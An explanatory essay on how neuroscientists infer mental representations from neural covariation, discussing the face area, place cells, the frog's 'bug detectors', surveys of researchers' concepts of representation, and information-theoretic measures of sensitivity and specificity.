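# Inferring mental representations from neural activity and behaviour: what covariation shows and what it leaves open

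## What it means to say that a brain state represents something

In cognitive science, a representation is a state in a person, animal or machine that stands for something and can be wrong about it. A belief that it is raining stands for the weather, and is false if the sky is clear. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain perception, memory and decision-making largely in terms of such states. No instrument shows what a brain state stands for, so they have to infer it. In neuroscience, they usually start from brain activity that changes reliably with something in the world.

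### The fusiform face area

The standard example is a patch of cortex on the underside of the brain. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people and found in 12 of them a region of the fusiform gyrus that was significantly more active when they looked at faces than at common objects. The researchers located the region in each person separately, then tested rival explanations in groups of five by comparing its responses to intact and scrambled faces, faces and houses, and faces and hands. For instance, a region that responded to anything human should respond about as strongly to hands as to faces, and this one did not. They concluded that the region is selectively involved in perceiving faces. Many neuroscientists make the further claim that it represents faces.

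Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking oxygen in the blood. It divides the brain into voxels, blocks of tissue typically two or three millimetres on a side. When the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a voxel become more active overall, they draw in oxygen-rich blood, and the voxel's signal rises a few seconds later. A microelectrode, a fine conducting tip lowered into the tissue, picks up the voltage pulses, or spikes, of one neuron or a few neighbours. Each spike lasts about a millisecond. Researchers therefore can't tell from a voxel's signal which of its neurons changed, and a microelectrode can track one neuron closely but miss the thousands around it.

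The claim that the face area represents faces involves a vehicle, a content and evidence. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here some pattern of activity in that patch of cortex. The content is what the vehicle stands for, here a face, or perhaps that a face is present. The evidence is covariation, a reliable statistical relation between an internal state and a feature of the world. A feature is any property that can take different values, such as whether a picture shows a face. Kanwisher and her colleagues measured covariation, but their scans could not show which neurons form the vehicle, and the content has been disputed ever since.

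The dispute is about whether expertise explains the face area's response. Nearly everyone is an expert at telling faces apart, so an area that handles fine distinctions within any familiar category would also respond strongly to faces. Researchers who favour this account point to people with long experience of cars, birds or chess, and to people trained on invented objects called greebles. As *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* recounts, expertise in both groups goes with increased selectivity in the face area for the objects they know well. Expertise is then a confound, meaning another feature that varies along with the one under study and could explain the result. Kanwisher and her colleagues thought their comparisons had ruled out such an explanation, but the expertise researchers disagreed. More scans of faces and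 houses would not have settled the dispute, because both accounts predict the same result for that comparison.

### Natural signs and the possibility of error

Whatever represents must also be able to misrepresent, that is, to have a content that does not match how things are. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, describe this as one of the few points on which philosophers who study representation agree. A map meets this condition because it can show a bridge where there is none. Covariation alone is not enough to meet it. Smoke covaries with fire, and the number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the age of the tree. Philosophers call these natural signs, and a natural sign cannot be mistaken. If someone sees smoke from a theatre's smoke machine and shouts "fire", the mistake lies in that person's interpretation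 of the smoke.

The best candidate for an error in the face area is face pareidolia, the experience of seeing a face in an object such as a piece of fruit or a tree. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, showed people 96 photographs: 32 human faces, 32 objects with an illusory face, and 32 objects of the same kinds without one. Raters scored how easily they could see a face on a scale from 0 to 10, giving the illusory faces 6.3 on average and the matched objects 0.7. The researchers then trained a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a feature from an internal state, on the fMRI patterns. It could distinguish the illusory faces from the matched objects using activity in the face area, but not using activity in nearby regions selective for objects or for scenes. Magnetic recordings, which have much finer timing,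 showed that the brain's response to an illusory face at first resembled its response to a real one, but within about 250 milliseconds resembled its response to an ordinary object. Wardle and colleagues call pareidolia a natural error of face detection, which is accurate if the content of the early activity is "here is a face".

Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from the temporal cortex of eight macaques. Face-selective sites responded more to objects with illusory faces than to matched controls, but people's ratings of how face-like each picture looked explained only about 0 to 2 per cent of the variation in those responses. When the researchers cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, human viewers found the faces much harder to see, but the same pictures still produced the stronger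 responses. The sites responded mainly to the quarter with the "eyes", which in isolation is just part of an object.

If the content of this firing is "an eye-like part is here", then the firing was accurate, because such a part was there. The same spikes count as a mistake under one content and as accurate under another, so nobody can identify a misrepresentation before deciding what determines content, and there are several competing theories about that. Sharma and colleagues compared monkey neurons with human ratings, and the human face area may behave differently, but their result still shows that calling a response an error assumes a view about its content.

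### How covariation became the usual evidence

According to Sharma and colleagues, the practice of interpreting a neuron by what it responds to began with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who proposed that cells early in the visual system encode simple features such as edges and their orientations. In this easily copied procedure, an experimenter presents many stimuli, notes which ones make the cell fire, and describes the cell by its response profile. Later researchers found cells further along the visual pathway that were selective for faces and for hands, and suggested that these cells underlie the perception of faces and hands.

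Psychologists had meanwhile inferred internal representations from behaviour alone. In 1948 Edward Tolman argued that a rat learning a maze acquires something like a map of it, which he called a cognitive map. His evidence was that rats that had wandered through a maze without any reward ran it like trained rats almost immediately after food appeared at the end. This is hard to explain if they had learned only to repeat rewarded turns.

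O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, brought the two lines together. Their short reference list includes both Hubel's 1959 paper on cells in the cat's visual cortex and Tolman's on cognitive maps. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, were known to do badly in mazes. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested that these rats had lost the system that supplies the map. To test the idea, according to the British Psychological Society, they put microelectrodes into the brains of 23 rats and recorded while the animals moved freely. The work led to the discovery of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

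If a cell fires when an animal is in one corner of a platform, its firing covaries with the animal's location, but more evidence is needed to show that the cell is part of a map. A map, in Tolman's sense, guides an animal along a route, and covariation does not by itself show that the animal uses the cell's firing for anything. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky called their evidence preliminary, but neuroscientists kept making this kind of inference, and they now say that place cells represent space about as readily as they say that the face area represents faces.

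Claims about mental representation rest mostly on three kinds of evidence: covariation, behaviour, and what people say about their own perceiving and thinking. Tolman relied on behaviour, and cognitive psychologists still do when they fit models to response times and errors and credit people with the representations in the best-fitting model.

### What researchers accept when asked

If "represents" in neuroscience simply meant "covaries with", the claim about the face area would be modest and well supported, and the philosophers' worry about smoke would be a disagreement over a word. Favela and Machery surveyed researchers to find out how they use "represents", and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and 736 people completed the study. Roughly 520 remained after exclusions, judging by the degrees of freedom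 in the analyses: about 175 neuroscientists, 160 psychologists, and the rest philosophers.

Participants in the survey read four short accounts of a made-up experiment in which brain activity rose when people saw certain pictures. After each account, they rated six descriptions of what the brain had done. Three used intentional verbs, which imply that one thing stands for another (the activity "represents", "is about" or "identifies" the stimulus). Two used causal verbs ("responds to" and "processes"), and the sixth used "carries information about". Ratings ran from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), with 4 as neutral.

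In one scenario of their survey, Favela and Machery had some participants read about a single neuron recorded with a microelectrode and others about the whole face area measured with fMRI. This made almost no difference to the answers, but the choice of verb had a large effect. Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about", while their average answer for "represents", "is about" and "identifies" was "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers clustered around the middle, so the average did not come from two opposed camps. Yet in the same survey, an overwhelming majority said that cognition involves representations.

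In another scenario, which varied specificity, some participants were told that the area responded only to faces and others that it also responded to houses. Perfect specificity made psychologists more willing to say "represents", by a reported d of 0.3 (three-tenths of a standard deviation). For neuroscientists the reported shift was 0.1, with a p-value of 0.059. Both effect sizes look too low, because by the usual formula the paper's t values (5.7 and 1.90) correspond to about 0.9 and 0.3 with groups of this size. The neuroscientists' answers moved in the same direction as the psychologists', and a sample of 175 would usually miss a shift of that size at the strict threshold of 0.005 that Favela and Machery had set. It is therefore safer to say that they did not detect an effect than that neuroscientists are indifferent to specificity. Even the psychologists who were told that the area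 responded only to faces stayed well short of confident agreement.

Another scenario tested whether information about function affected the ratings. All participants read that the area's activity correlated perfectly with the stimulus, and some also learned, from a sentence and two figures, that the area belonged to a larger network for recognising faces. This added information had no detectable effect on the ratings of "represents", although most philosophers would expect it to matter because it suggests that the rest of the brain uses the activity. The manipulation may have been weak, though, because the face area is famous and participants who already knew about it could have assumed that it had a function without being told.

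The last scenario described an area that responds to faces and on one occasion responds to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call this a misrepresentation, but the average answers of neuroscientists and psychologists fell significantly on the disagreeing side of neutral. Philosophers were less reluctant to call it one. Favela and Machery infer that scientists' concept of representation does not separate representations from natural signs. A reader of *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, their summary of the study on a philosophy blog, offered the more mundane explanation that a careful scientist might want to know much more about what an area does before calling its response a mistake. They conceded in reply that the data could not exclude this.

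### Working evidence or working definition

These answers count against the convenient reading of "represents" as "covaries with". If the two meant the same thing, people who accepted "responds to" should have accepted "represents" too, especially when the correlation was perfect. Machery made this argument in a discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) hosted, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, against two participants who think that neuroscientists mean little more than correlation or information. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that talk of representation connects an account of causes in the brain to the ability it is supposed to explain, such as recognising a friend. The neuroscientist John Krakauer said that people rarely talk about representation when describing the stretch reflex, although the signals from a muscle vary with its position and velocity,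 but use the word when they find the same sort of correlation in the prefrontal cortex during a more cognitive task. Machery agreed that this was plausible and pointed out that it could be tested against published texts.

Researchers were less hesitant in an earlier survey, reported in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (Vilarroya, 2017). Vilarroya wrote to 266 researchers who had published on place cells or fMRI patterns and had used the word "representation" in print, and asked for their intuitive definitions. Of the 102 who answered, all but one named something neural and something in the environment. They variously said that the neural activity points to the environmental feature, carries information about it, encodes it, or maps it. Vilarroya thought most would accept a minimal definition on which the activity "stands for" the feature. This definition requires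 more than covariation, but it leaves open what standing for something involves.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Vilarroya's respondents were explaining a word they had already chosen to use, while Favela and Machery's were describing a bare experimental result and chose the plainer verbs on offer. Neuroscientists seem to use covariation as working evidence for representation without having settled what they would be claiming beyond the covariation. The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, an essay by 16 researchers who disagree about the definition, shows why this has become awkward. Recent recordings show that activity across the brain, even in early sensory areas, correlates with an animal's movements, choices and engagement. If every such correlation counts as a representation, calling activity a representation means only that it correlates with something.

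### Whether the concept needs repair

Favela and Machery ended their 2023 paper with two options. Scientists could reform the concept of representation by specifying what a representation must do and how it differs from a sign, or they could drop it and describe the brain in causal and informational terms, which their respondents preferred anyway. In the *Precis* they doubted that either would happen and added a third option, living with the imprecision. Biologists have long managed with a loose concept of the gene, and such looseness may help people in different fields talk to one another. By the time of their discussion with Middlebrooks, they gave this option more weight, although Favela said he would still prefer to get rid of the term. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, calls the tolerant view a "sad fate" for such an important concept. He thinks that mental representations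 are real, that diseases such as Alzheimer's destroy them, and that calling correlations "representations" creates a false impression that neuroscience has begun to explain mental representations.

Richmond (2023), in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, objects that the survey could not have supported the paper's original conclusion that the concept should be reformed or eliminated. The survey tested whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and everything else. Their hesitation would justify reform or elimination only if the concept's purpose is to sort activity this way, or if its other uses depend on such sorting. Scientists also use concepts in other ways, as when engineers model traffic with the equations of fluids. A survey asking those engineers whether traffic is a fluid would not test whether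 the model is useful. Richmond would rather test what researchers can predict or explain once they have described a system as representational.

This criticism of the design is fair, but the analogy with traffic engineering is limited. Neuroscientists publish findings that a brain area represents one thing and not another, and they argue over them, whereas traffic engineers do not publish findings that a motorway is a fluid. Favela and Machery give the example of motor areas that become active when people think about the meanings of words. Some researchers count this activity as part of the concept, and others call it incidental. Disputes like this one require researchers to sort the activity into one category or the other.

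In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that the concept is ambiguous but not defective. They say it is meant to help explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory, and nobody yet knows what a good explanation will look like. It might refer to single neurons, networks or patterns that unfold over time, and the abilities are loosely defined. A precise definition now would rule out candidates for no good reason, so the ambiguity has to be reduced gradually as results come in. A commenter on their post asked how scientists will recognise success if the goal is so vague, and added that no amount of firing-rate data will settle what a state is about.

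Their own example lends some support to that last complaint. Pressing gently on a closed eye makes you see patches of light, because neurons in the retina respond to mechanical pressure as well as to photons, so their activity covaries with both. A recording of the neurons' responses would not show which of the two they represent. Scientists say that they represent light and never that they represent pressure, and Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa explain this choice by the neurons' role in vision.

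## Choosing what a claim of representation must show

Researchers who use the retina's role in vision to decide what its activity represents are relying on a standard for representation. Philosophers have proposed several others, and each calls for different evidence. If content depends on evolutionary history, researchers have to find out what the activity did for the animal's ancestors. If it depends on structure, they have to look for something like a map. Until researchers settle on a standard, they cannot tell which result would count against the claim.

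### The frog's convexity detectors

Since the 1980s, philosophers have tried out theories of content on a cell in the frog's eye. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, which carry signals from the retina to the brain. They placed the frog in front of an aluminium hemisphere and used magnets to move objects around on its inner surface, whereas earlier physiologists had mostly flashed small spots of light at the eye.

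They found four main kinds of fibre, and named one of them the net convexity detector. It fires when a small dark object with a sharp, curved edge moves into its receptive field, the patch of the scene to which it responds, and keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to a dark square wider than the field if the square enters edge first, but responds well if it enters corner first. The researchers also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They felt tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", a phrase that NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* quote.

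A frog will leap at anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one, including a dangled piece of meat, but it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. The 1959 recordings could not show that the convexity detectors trigger this leap, because the frogs lay motionless on a cork platform throughout. Philosophers usually make the natural assumption that they do, and most of their arguments about the frog depend on it.

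### Why covariation leaves no room for error

On the simplest theory of content, a representation can never be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes this "crude causal theory", on which a state R represents that an F is present if and only if every occurrence of R is caused by the presence of an F. Suppose a frog's detector fires at a pellet and the frog snaps at it. Because pellets sometimes cause the firing, its content must be at least "fly or pellet". If a bit of meat also sets the detector off, the content must be at least "fly or pellet or meat". Each apparent error widens the content, so the firing is always accurate. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for a statement joined by "or".

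One might accept the result for a frog, but it is much harder to accept for people. If Joan glimpses a small fox and believes she has seen a cat, the crude theory implies that she believes, correctly, that she has seen a cat or a small fox.

Replacing "every" with "most" does not help much. Suppose that small dark moving things are in view 10 per cent of the time, that 70 per cent of them are insects, and that the detector fires at all small dark moving things and nothing else. Its firing then raises the probability of an insect from 7 to 70 per cent, and that of a small dark moving thing from 10 to 100 per cent. If the detector represents whatever covaries best with its firing, it represents small dark moving things, including the pellet. The pattern of light on the retina probably covaries with the firing even more closely than the object does, so choosing content by strength of covariation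 tends to favour things closer to the sense organ.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes two ways content can be indeterminate. In horizontal indeterminacy, the candidate contents lie at different points along one causal path, such as the fly and the light it reflects. In vertical indeterminacy, they are different properties of one thing, such as the fly's being small, dark and nutritious. A theory of content has to identify a sensible candidate in both cases.

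### Information with a function

Fred Dretske kept covariation in his account of representation and added biological function. In his terms, a state R indicates that C is the case if C is the case and, given R and suitable background conditions, the probability of C is 1. This definition requires C to be true, so nothing can indicate falsely. An organ can, however, have a function and fail to perform it. On the account that most of these philosophers prefer, an organ's function is whatever selection favoured organs of that type for doing, so a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If selection preserved the frog's detectors because they indicated flies, then a detector that fires at a pellet misrepresents it as a fly.

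This theory is very attractive because it explains error without appealing to an interpreter. The firing is wrong in much the same sense that a failing heart is malfunctioning. The theory also explains why smoke is only a natural sign, since no selection process produced smoke to indicate fire.

A probability of 1 is a demanding condition, since some of the moving specks a frog sees aren't flies. *Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini 2018) relaxes it, so that a signal carries information that P if it raises the probability that P. Whichever version researchers adopt, they need statistics from the animal's normal surroundings, because a detector exposed only to black disks on magnets will covary perfectly with those disks. Researchers also need reason to believe that selection or learning preserved the state because of the information it carried.

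The function could still be to indicate flies, food or small dark things, and people who accept this general approach disagree about which. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* compares two versions. In Karen Neander's version, a simple perceptual state represents F if it has the function of being caused by F, and in the other, if it has the function of covarying with F. These can give different contents. Being nutritious has no effect on a retina, so the causal version favours "small dark moving thing" for the frog, which means the frog makes no error when it responds to a pellet.

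Even this modest content allows for error. Lettvin and colleagues found that objects lighter than the background produced almost no response unless they cast a slight shadow at the edge. When a pale object sets off the detector in this way, the response is plausibly a misrepresentation. Physiologists could produce such cases at will, but none would be a misrepresentation if every cause of the response counted as part of its content.

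### What later processes need

In Ruth Millikan's account, as Artiga explains it, a sender produces a representation and a receiver acts on it, and both have biological functions. The content is the feature that has to appear in the simplest explanation of the receiver's past success. The frog's receiver is the circuitry that aims and triggers the snap. Snapping kept the frog's ancestors alive when there was an insect to catch, so the content is something like "insect there", and the representation is false when a pellet triggers it. The pattern of light on the retina is not part of the content, because it did not nourish the frog's ancestors.

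The case for looking at the receiver is strongest when some mistakes do much more harm than others. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, give the example of animals that flee from a dark, looming shape. The activity that drives the escape may covary closely with looming and much less closely with predators, because fleeing needlessly does little harm, while failing to flee from a predator may be fatal. But looming light is itself harmless, so fleeing makes sense only if there is danger. On Millikan's approach, the activity can therefore represent a predator even if most of the alarms are false, and a researcher who looked only for the strongest correlation would wrongly conclude that it represents looming.

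Vertical indeterminacy is harder to remove. The flies that fed ancestral frogs were nutritious, free of poison and small enough to swallow, and all these properties help explain why snapping at them succeeded. One could say that the frog's detector represents all of them at once. Artiga objects that this makes its content determinate but implausible, and cites Neander's remark that a theory on which every mental state represents "Today is Tuesday" would be determinate too.

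Dretske and Nicholas Shea both allow learning, as well as natural selection, to supply functions. Shea, like Millikan, ties content to the outcomes that a system's behaviour has come to secure. Including learning makes the standard much easier to apply in a laboratory, since experimenters can control what a rat learns but biologists can't rerun the evolution of frogs. If a rat gets food for pressing a lever after a high tone, however loud or soft, the experimenter knows that pitch explains the rat's success and loudness does not. There is then a good case that a cell whose firing drives the press represents pitch, even if loudness also affects its firing. The experimenter still has to show that the firing drives the press, which takes more than recording from the cell.

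The same approach would help determine what is represented by the face cells that respond to an eye-like part of an object. If later processes use the cells' activity to recognise other animals, there is a case that the cells represent faces, in which case firing at a pair of cupboard knobs is an error. If later processes use the activity to direct the gaze towards eyes, the cells more likely represent eyes.

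### Structure that the system exploits

A map of York represents the city's streets because its lines are laid out like the streets and because someone uses it to find their way. Robert Cummins and William Ramsey take maps and models as their examples of genuine representation. On this view, a set of internal states represents a set of things when relations among the states match relations among the things and the system uses that match. Ramsey argued that much of what scientists call representation does not qualify, in a book that Tonneau (2011) reviews in *Metaphor and Truth*. A cell that merely reacts to a stimulus is a receptor, and Ramsey thinks calling it a representation adds nothing.

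*Representation and Covariation* (Cummins, 1989) separates the question of which things serve as representations from the question of what gives them their content. Cummins later added the idea of a target, the thing a representation is aimed at on a given occasion. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with someone who mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. The target is the paper and the content is "cat". Error is a mismatch between the two, so even an accurate map of York is wrong when a driver uses it in Leeds.

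A single convexity detector meets this standard poorly, because one fibre that fires more or less has little structure that could match anything. The frog's brain as a whole meets it better. The fibres of the optic nerve are thoroughly scrambled on their way to the tectum, the frog's main visual centre, but Lettvin and colleagues found that they end there in four aligned layers, each forming a continuous map of the retina. When the researchers cut the nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to their original regions and restored the layers.

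To show that the frog exploits the map, someone has to disturb the correspondence and see whether behaviour goes wrong in the matching way. Roger Sperry did this in the 1940s by rotating frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. The frogs then struck in the opposite direction from the prey. This is good evidence that activity at a point in the tectum stands for a direction in space, though it doesn't help decide whether the activity represents a fly or a speck.

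According to Artiga (2026), proponents of structural accounts hope to find processes that scientists cannot easily explain without representations, and so to answer philosophers who would drop the notion. The brain's navigation system is a promising candidate. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes how place cells seem to work with grid cells, which fire at regular intervals across a space, to track an animal's distance and direction from earlier locations. Researchers have still debated whether place cells represent where the animal is or where it intends to go.

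Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that supporters of structural representations are committed to their being observable in neuronal activity, and that nobody has observed one at any scale. The map in the frog's tectum does not obviously refute him, because it lies in the arrangement of nerve endings and his claim concerns activity.

### Representations that explain behaviour

All of these standards can begin with a recording, but Tolman credited rats with cognitive maps more than twenty years before anyone recorded a place cell. In *The Evidence for Representations*, Aizawa defends this kind of reasoning. He calls it abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. He distinguishes it from inference to the best explanation, which also needs a rule for choosing among rival hypotheses.

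The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought such reasoning worthless because psychologists could invent whatever inner ideas they needed to account for behaviour. Aizawa replies with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning work on how nerve cells fire, which he argues relied on abduction. If unobserved entities are acceptable there, psychologists need a reason to reject them beyond their being unobserved. This answers a blanket ban on unobserved entities, but not Skinner's complaint that inner ideas are too easy to invent. Aizawa accepts that abduction from behaviour may have limits and that nobody has yet worked out what they are.

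Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan also think that the debate has relied too heavily on the responses of single neurons. On their view, as Sprevak and Fallon summarise it in *Intro to the Symposium*, to posit a neural representation is to posit a "latent structure" that governs the behaviour of the whole organism, whatever physical form that structure takes. Memory shows why this view is attractive. Someone who learned a telephone number years ago still remembers it while thinking about something else, so there may be no current activity that covaries with the number. The stored trace might consist of changes in molecules, in the connections between neurons, or in groups of cells. Mace, in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, says that present methods cannot determine which of these is the vehicle. Behaviour can still provide strong evidence that a memory is stored, even when its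 vehicle is unknown.

The frog's behaviour gives little support for an inner representation of this kind. A trigger that responds to moving specks explains why the frog leaps at dangled meat and why it starves among motionless food. Lettvin and colleagues report that a frog remembers a moving thing as long as it stays in view and nothing distracts the animal. But the convexity detector goes on firing after an object stops, so a simple lingering response might explain this apparent memory too. Behaviour provides better evidence when it fits something the animal cannot currently sense. Baker and colleagues mention an animal that anticipates the movements of a predator behind it. A similar case is Tolman's rats, which had learned their maze before it held any food.

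### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks it is a mistake to search for a representation's one correct content. According to Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, she accepts that the vehicles are real physical structures, and that a scientific theory maps them onto a mathematical function that the system computes. Statements about what the vehicles represent are a "gloss" on that theory, not part of it. They connect the computation to the ability under study and pick out the part of the causal chain that interests the scientist. Egan denies that any real relation between a brain state and the world is enough to determine exactly what the state is about.

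The frog example fits Egan's view. "Net convexity detector" describes an operation on an image, which anyone can test with disks and squares. "Bug perceiver" connects that operation to what the frog eats. On Egan's view, someone studying the retina who prefers to speak of specks needn't disagree about anything with someone studying feeding who prefers to speak of insects, and the decades of argument over the frog have been about which gloss to use.

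Chirimuuta, in *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), similarly argues that neuroscientists say a visual neuron represents an edge, and not the activity of the cells that feed into it, because they want to know how perception connects an animal to its surroundings. The distant object is the most relevant cause for that purpose. Richmond likewise thinks that talk of representation lets scientists use the structure of one domain to understand another. Researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of heavenly bodies, describe one of its pin-and-slot parts in terms of the Moon's uneven motion. They can understand how the part works from that description, whether or not the part meets a philosopher's definition of representing the Moon.

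Mace and Roskies doubt that content separates neatly from the theory. Experimenters have to find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with something the signals might represent, such as a cue or a movement, and they then revise the vehicle and the content together. A researcher might first take the vehicle to be the firing rate of one cell and later settle on the timing of spikes across a population. Mace and Roskies argue that if Egan is a realist about vehicles, she cannot easily dismiss the content that led scientists to them. This shows that content is indispensable in research, but it is a weaker objection to her account of a finished theory, since scientists may need content to develop a theory that can then do without it. Mace and Roskies also allow that a purely causal account might be possible in the end.

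Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, suspects that content pragmatism is unstable. She thinks that under scrutiny it risks becoming one of the views it was meant to replace, such as the view that mental content does not exist or the view that natural facts determine it.

### Causal mediators and the sceptical case

Krakauer and Ramsey, in *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, argue that what scientists commonly present as evidence for neural representations is not evidence for them at all. They directly criticise a proposal by Pohl and colleagues to organise such evidence under four headings, including how sensitive activity is to a feature and how specific it is. Their objection also applies to much of the work the proposal was meant to organise.

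When a visitor presses a doorbell, current flows through a wire and rings the bell. The current covaries with the press and causes the ring, but an electrician can explain and repair the doorbell without supposing that the current stands for a visitor. Krakauer and Ramsey call a neural state with this kind of role a "causal mediator". Scientists can predict the frog's snap from the speck it sees, the neural firing and the wiring, and adding that the firing means "fly" does not improve the prediction. Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which would depend on how higher-level computational operations use the state.

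They accept representations at higher levels. Krakauer, in the abstract for a debate on the subject, says that people need them to contemplate black holes or imagine Narnia. He thinks most intelligent behaviour does without them, and that an arctic fox survives without worrying about what ice is. He also rejects the idea that animals' cognitive maps are a first step towards human thought. He thinks that humans have overt representations and that science does not yet have a theory of them.

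Thomson and Piccinini take almost the opposite view, arguing that neural representations stopped being theoretical posits long ago and that experimenters now routinely observe and manipulate them, as they do neurons and spikes. On their account, a sensory representation must carry information about an external state and belong to a range of similar signals that map systematically onto a range of similar states, and the system must use these signals to guide behaviour. A motor representation must correlate with a future state of the world or the body, fit into a similar mapping, and cause the movements that bring that state about. They say experimenters have established all of this beyond reasonable doubt in many neural systems, using methods that do not depend on any view about representation. Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, also defends realism about representations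 as entities.

The experiments they rely on provide much stronger evidence than a correlation, but Krakauer and Ramsey could accept all of them. An experimenter who stimulates a group of cells and produces a movement has shown that the activity causes the movement. Whether the experimenter has also observed a representation depends on how representation is defined. Aizawa raises a similar doubt when he asks whether researchers observe representations or infer them from the correlation between a cell's firing and some feature of the environment.

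A reader of Mace's post asked what the word "representation" adds if researchers establish that something is a representation entirely by its causal role. Mace agreed that the causal organisation provides much of the explanation, but she thought that talk of representation helps researchers connect that organisation to things outside the animal.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "representation". Thomson and Piccinini say they are not explaining what is distinctive about mental representations, such as the ability to think about unicorns. In the discussion Middlebrooks hosted, Krakauer said he was willing to call the neuroscientists' notion "representation star" and keep the ordinary word for the mental kind. If both sides adopted those terms, they could agree on most claims about the frog.

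They would still differ over whether content explains anything in the brain. The sceptics seem to have the better case for the convexity detector, since the causal story predicts each snap. The idea of error helps with a different question, such as why a learning animal changes its response after a failure, although a sceptic can include the animal's history in the causal story. The sceptical case is weaker for what Thomson and Piccinini call uncoupled representations, which occur without the matching stimulus. If activity in a resting rat followed the route to a distant feeder and then guided the rat's choice of path, there would be no current stimulus from the feeder for the activity to pass on. A sceptic could still trace the causes back to earlier visits, but would find it hard to explain why that activity led to that path without mentioning the feeder's location.

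Baker and colleagues recommend combining four criteria: the activity must correspond to what it represents, help to cause behaviour, be necessary for the behaviour it enables, and have a function that determines which cases are errors. A claim that met all four would satisfy most of these philosophers, though perhaps not Krakauer and Ramsey.

| Standard | Evidence it requires | What would refute the claim |
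|---|---|---|
| Information with a function | The state carries information about the feature in normal surroundings, and selection or learning preserved it for that reason | The relation fails outside the laboratory, or the state persisted because of some other effect |
| What later processes need | Later processes act on the state, and their past success depended on the feature | No later process acts on the state, or its success never depended on the feature |
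| Exploited structure | Relations among states match relations among things, and behaviour depends on the match | Disturbing the match leaves behaviour unchanged |
| Explanation of behaviour | The animal behaves in ways that hypotheses without the representation fail to explain | A simpler hypothesis explains the same behaviour |
| Content as a gloss | The physical states compute the function in the model | The states compute a different function; the gloss itself can only be unhelpful |
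| The sceptics' higher standard | Higher-level operations consume the state in a way that goes beyond causal mediation | A causal-mediator account explains and predicts just as much |

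## Measuring how neural activity varies with a feature

Whichever standard of representation they adopt, researchers usually begin by showing that some brain activity varies with a feature of the world. They then have to determine how closely the two are related and whether another feature explains the relation. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts this evidence under four headings: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. It defines the first three with formulas from information theory. Functionality is how later processes use the activity, and the formulas do not cover it because it is causal.

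### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone should be about the value of a variable. If x takes the values x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p(x₁), p(x₂) and so on, its entropy is

H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

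The conditional entropy H(x|y) is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, once someone knows y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing y reduces the uncertainty:

I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

It comes out the same if x and y change places, and it is zero only when the two variables are statistically independent.

Pohl and colleagues write s for the feature of interest, r for the neural response and n for any other feature. Their measures all run from 0 to 1:

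- Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)
- Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)
- Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)
- Conditional sensitivity = I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that knowing the response removes. Specificity has the same numerator, but it is a share of the response's own variability. Invariance is high if the response ignores the other feature once the feature of interest is fixed. Conditional sensitivity is high if the response still helps someone work out s when they already know n. (Doctors use "sensitivity" and "specificity" for the rates at which a test correctly identifies the sick and the healthy, which are different quantities.)

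A response can be very sensitive but not very specific. Suppose a group of neurons has 1,024 equally likely patterns of firing, or 10 bits of entropy. Half of the patterns occur only when a face is present, and the other half only when no face is present. An observer who sees the pattern can always tell whether there is a face, so sensitivity is 1. But the presence or absence of a face accounts for only 1 of the 10 bits, so specificity is 0.1. The other 9 bits might come from noise, arousal or the identity of the face.

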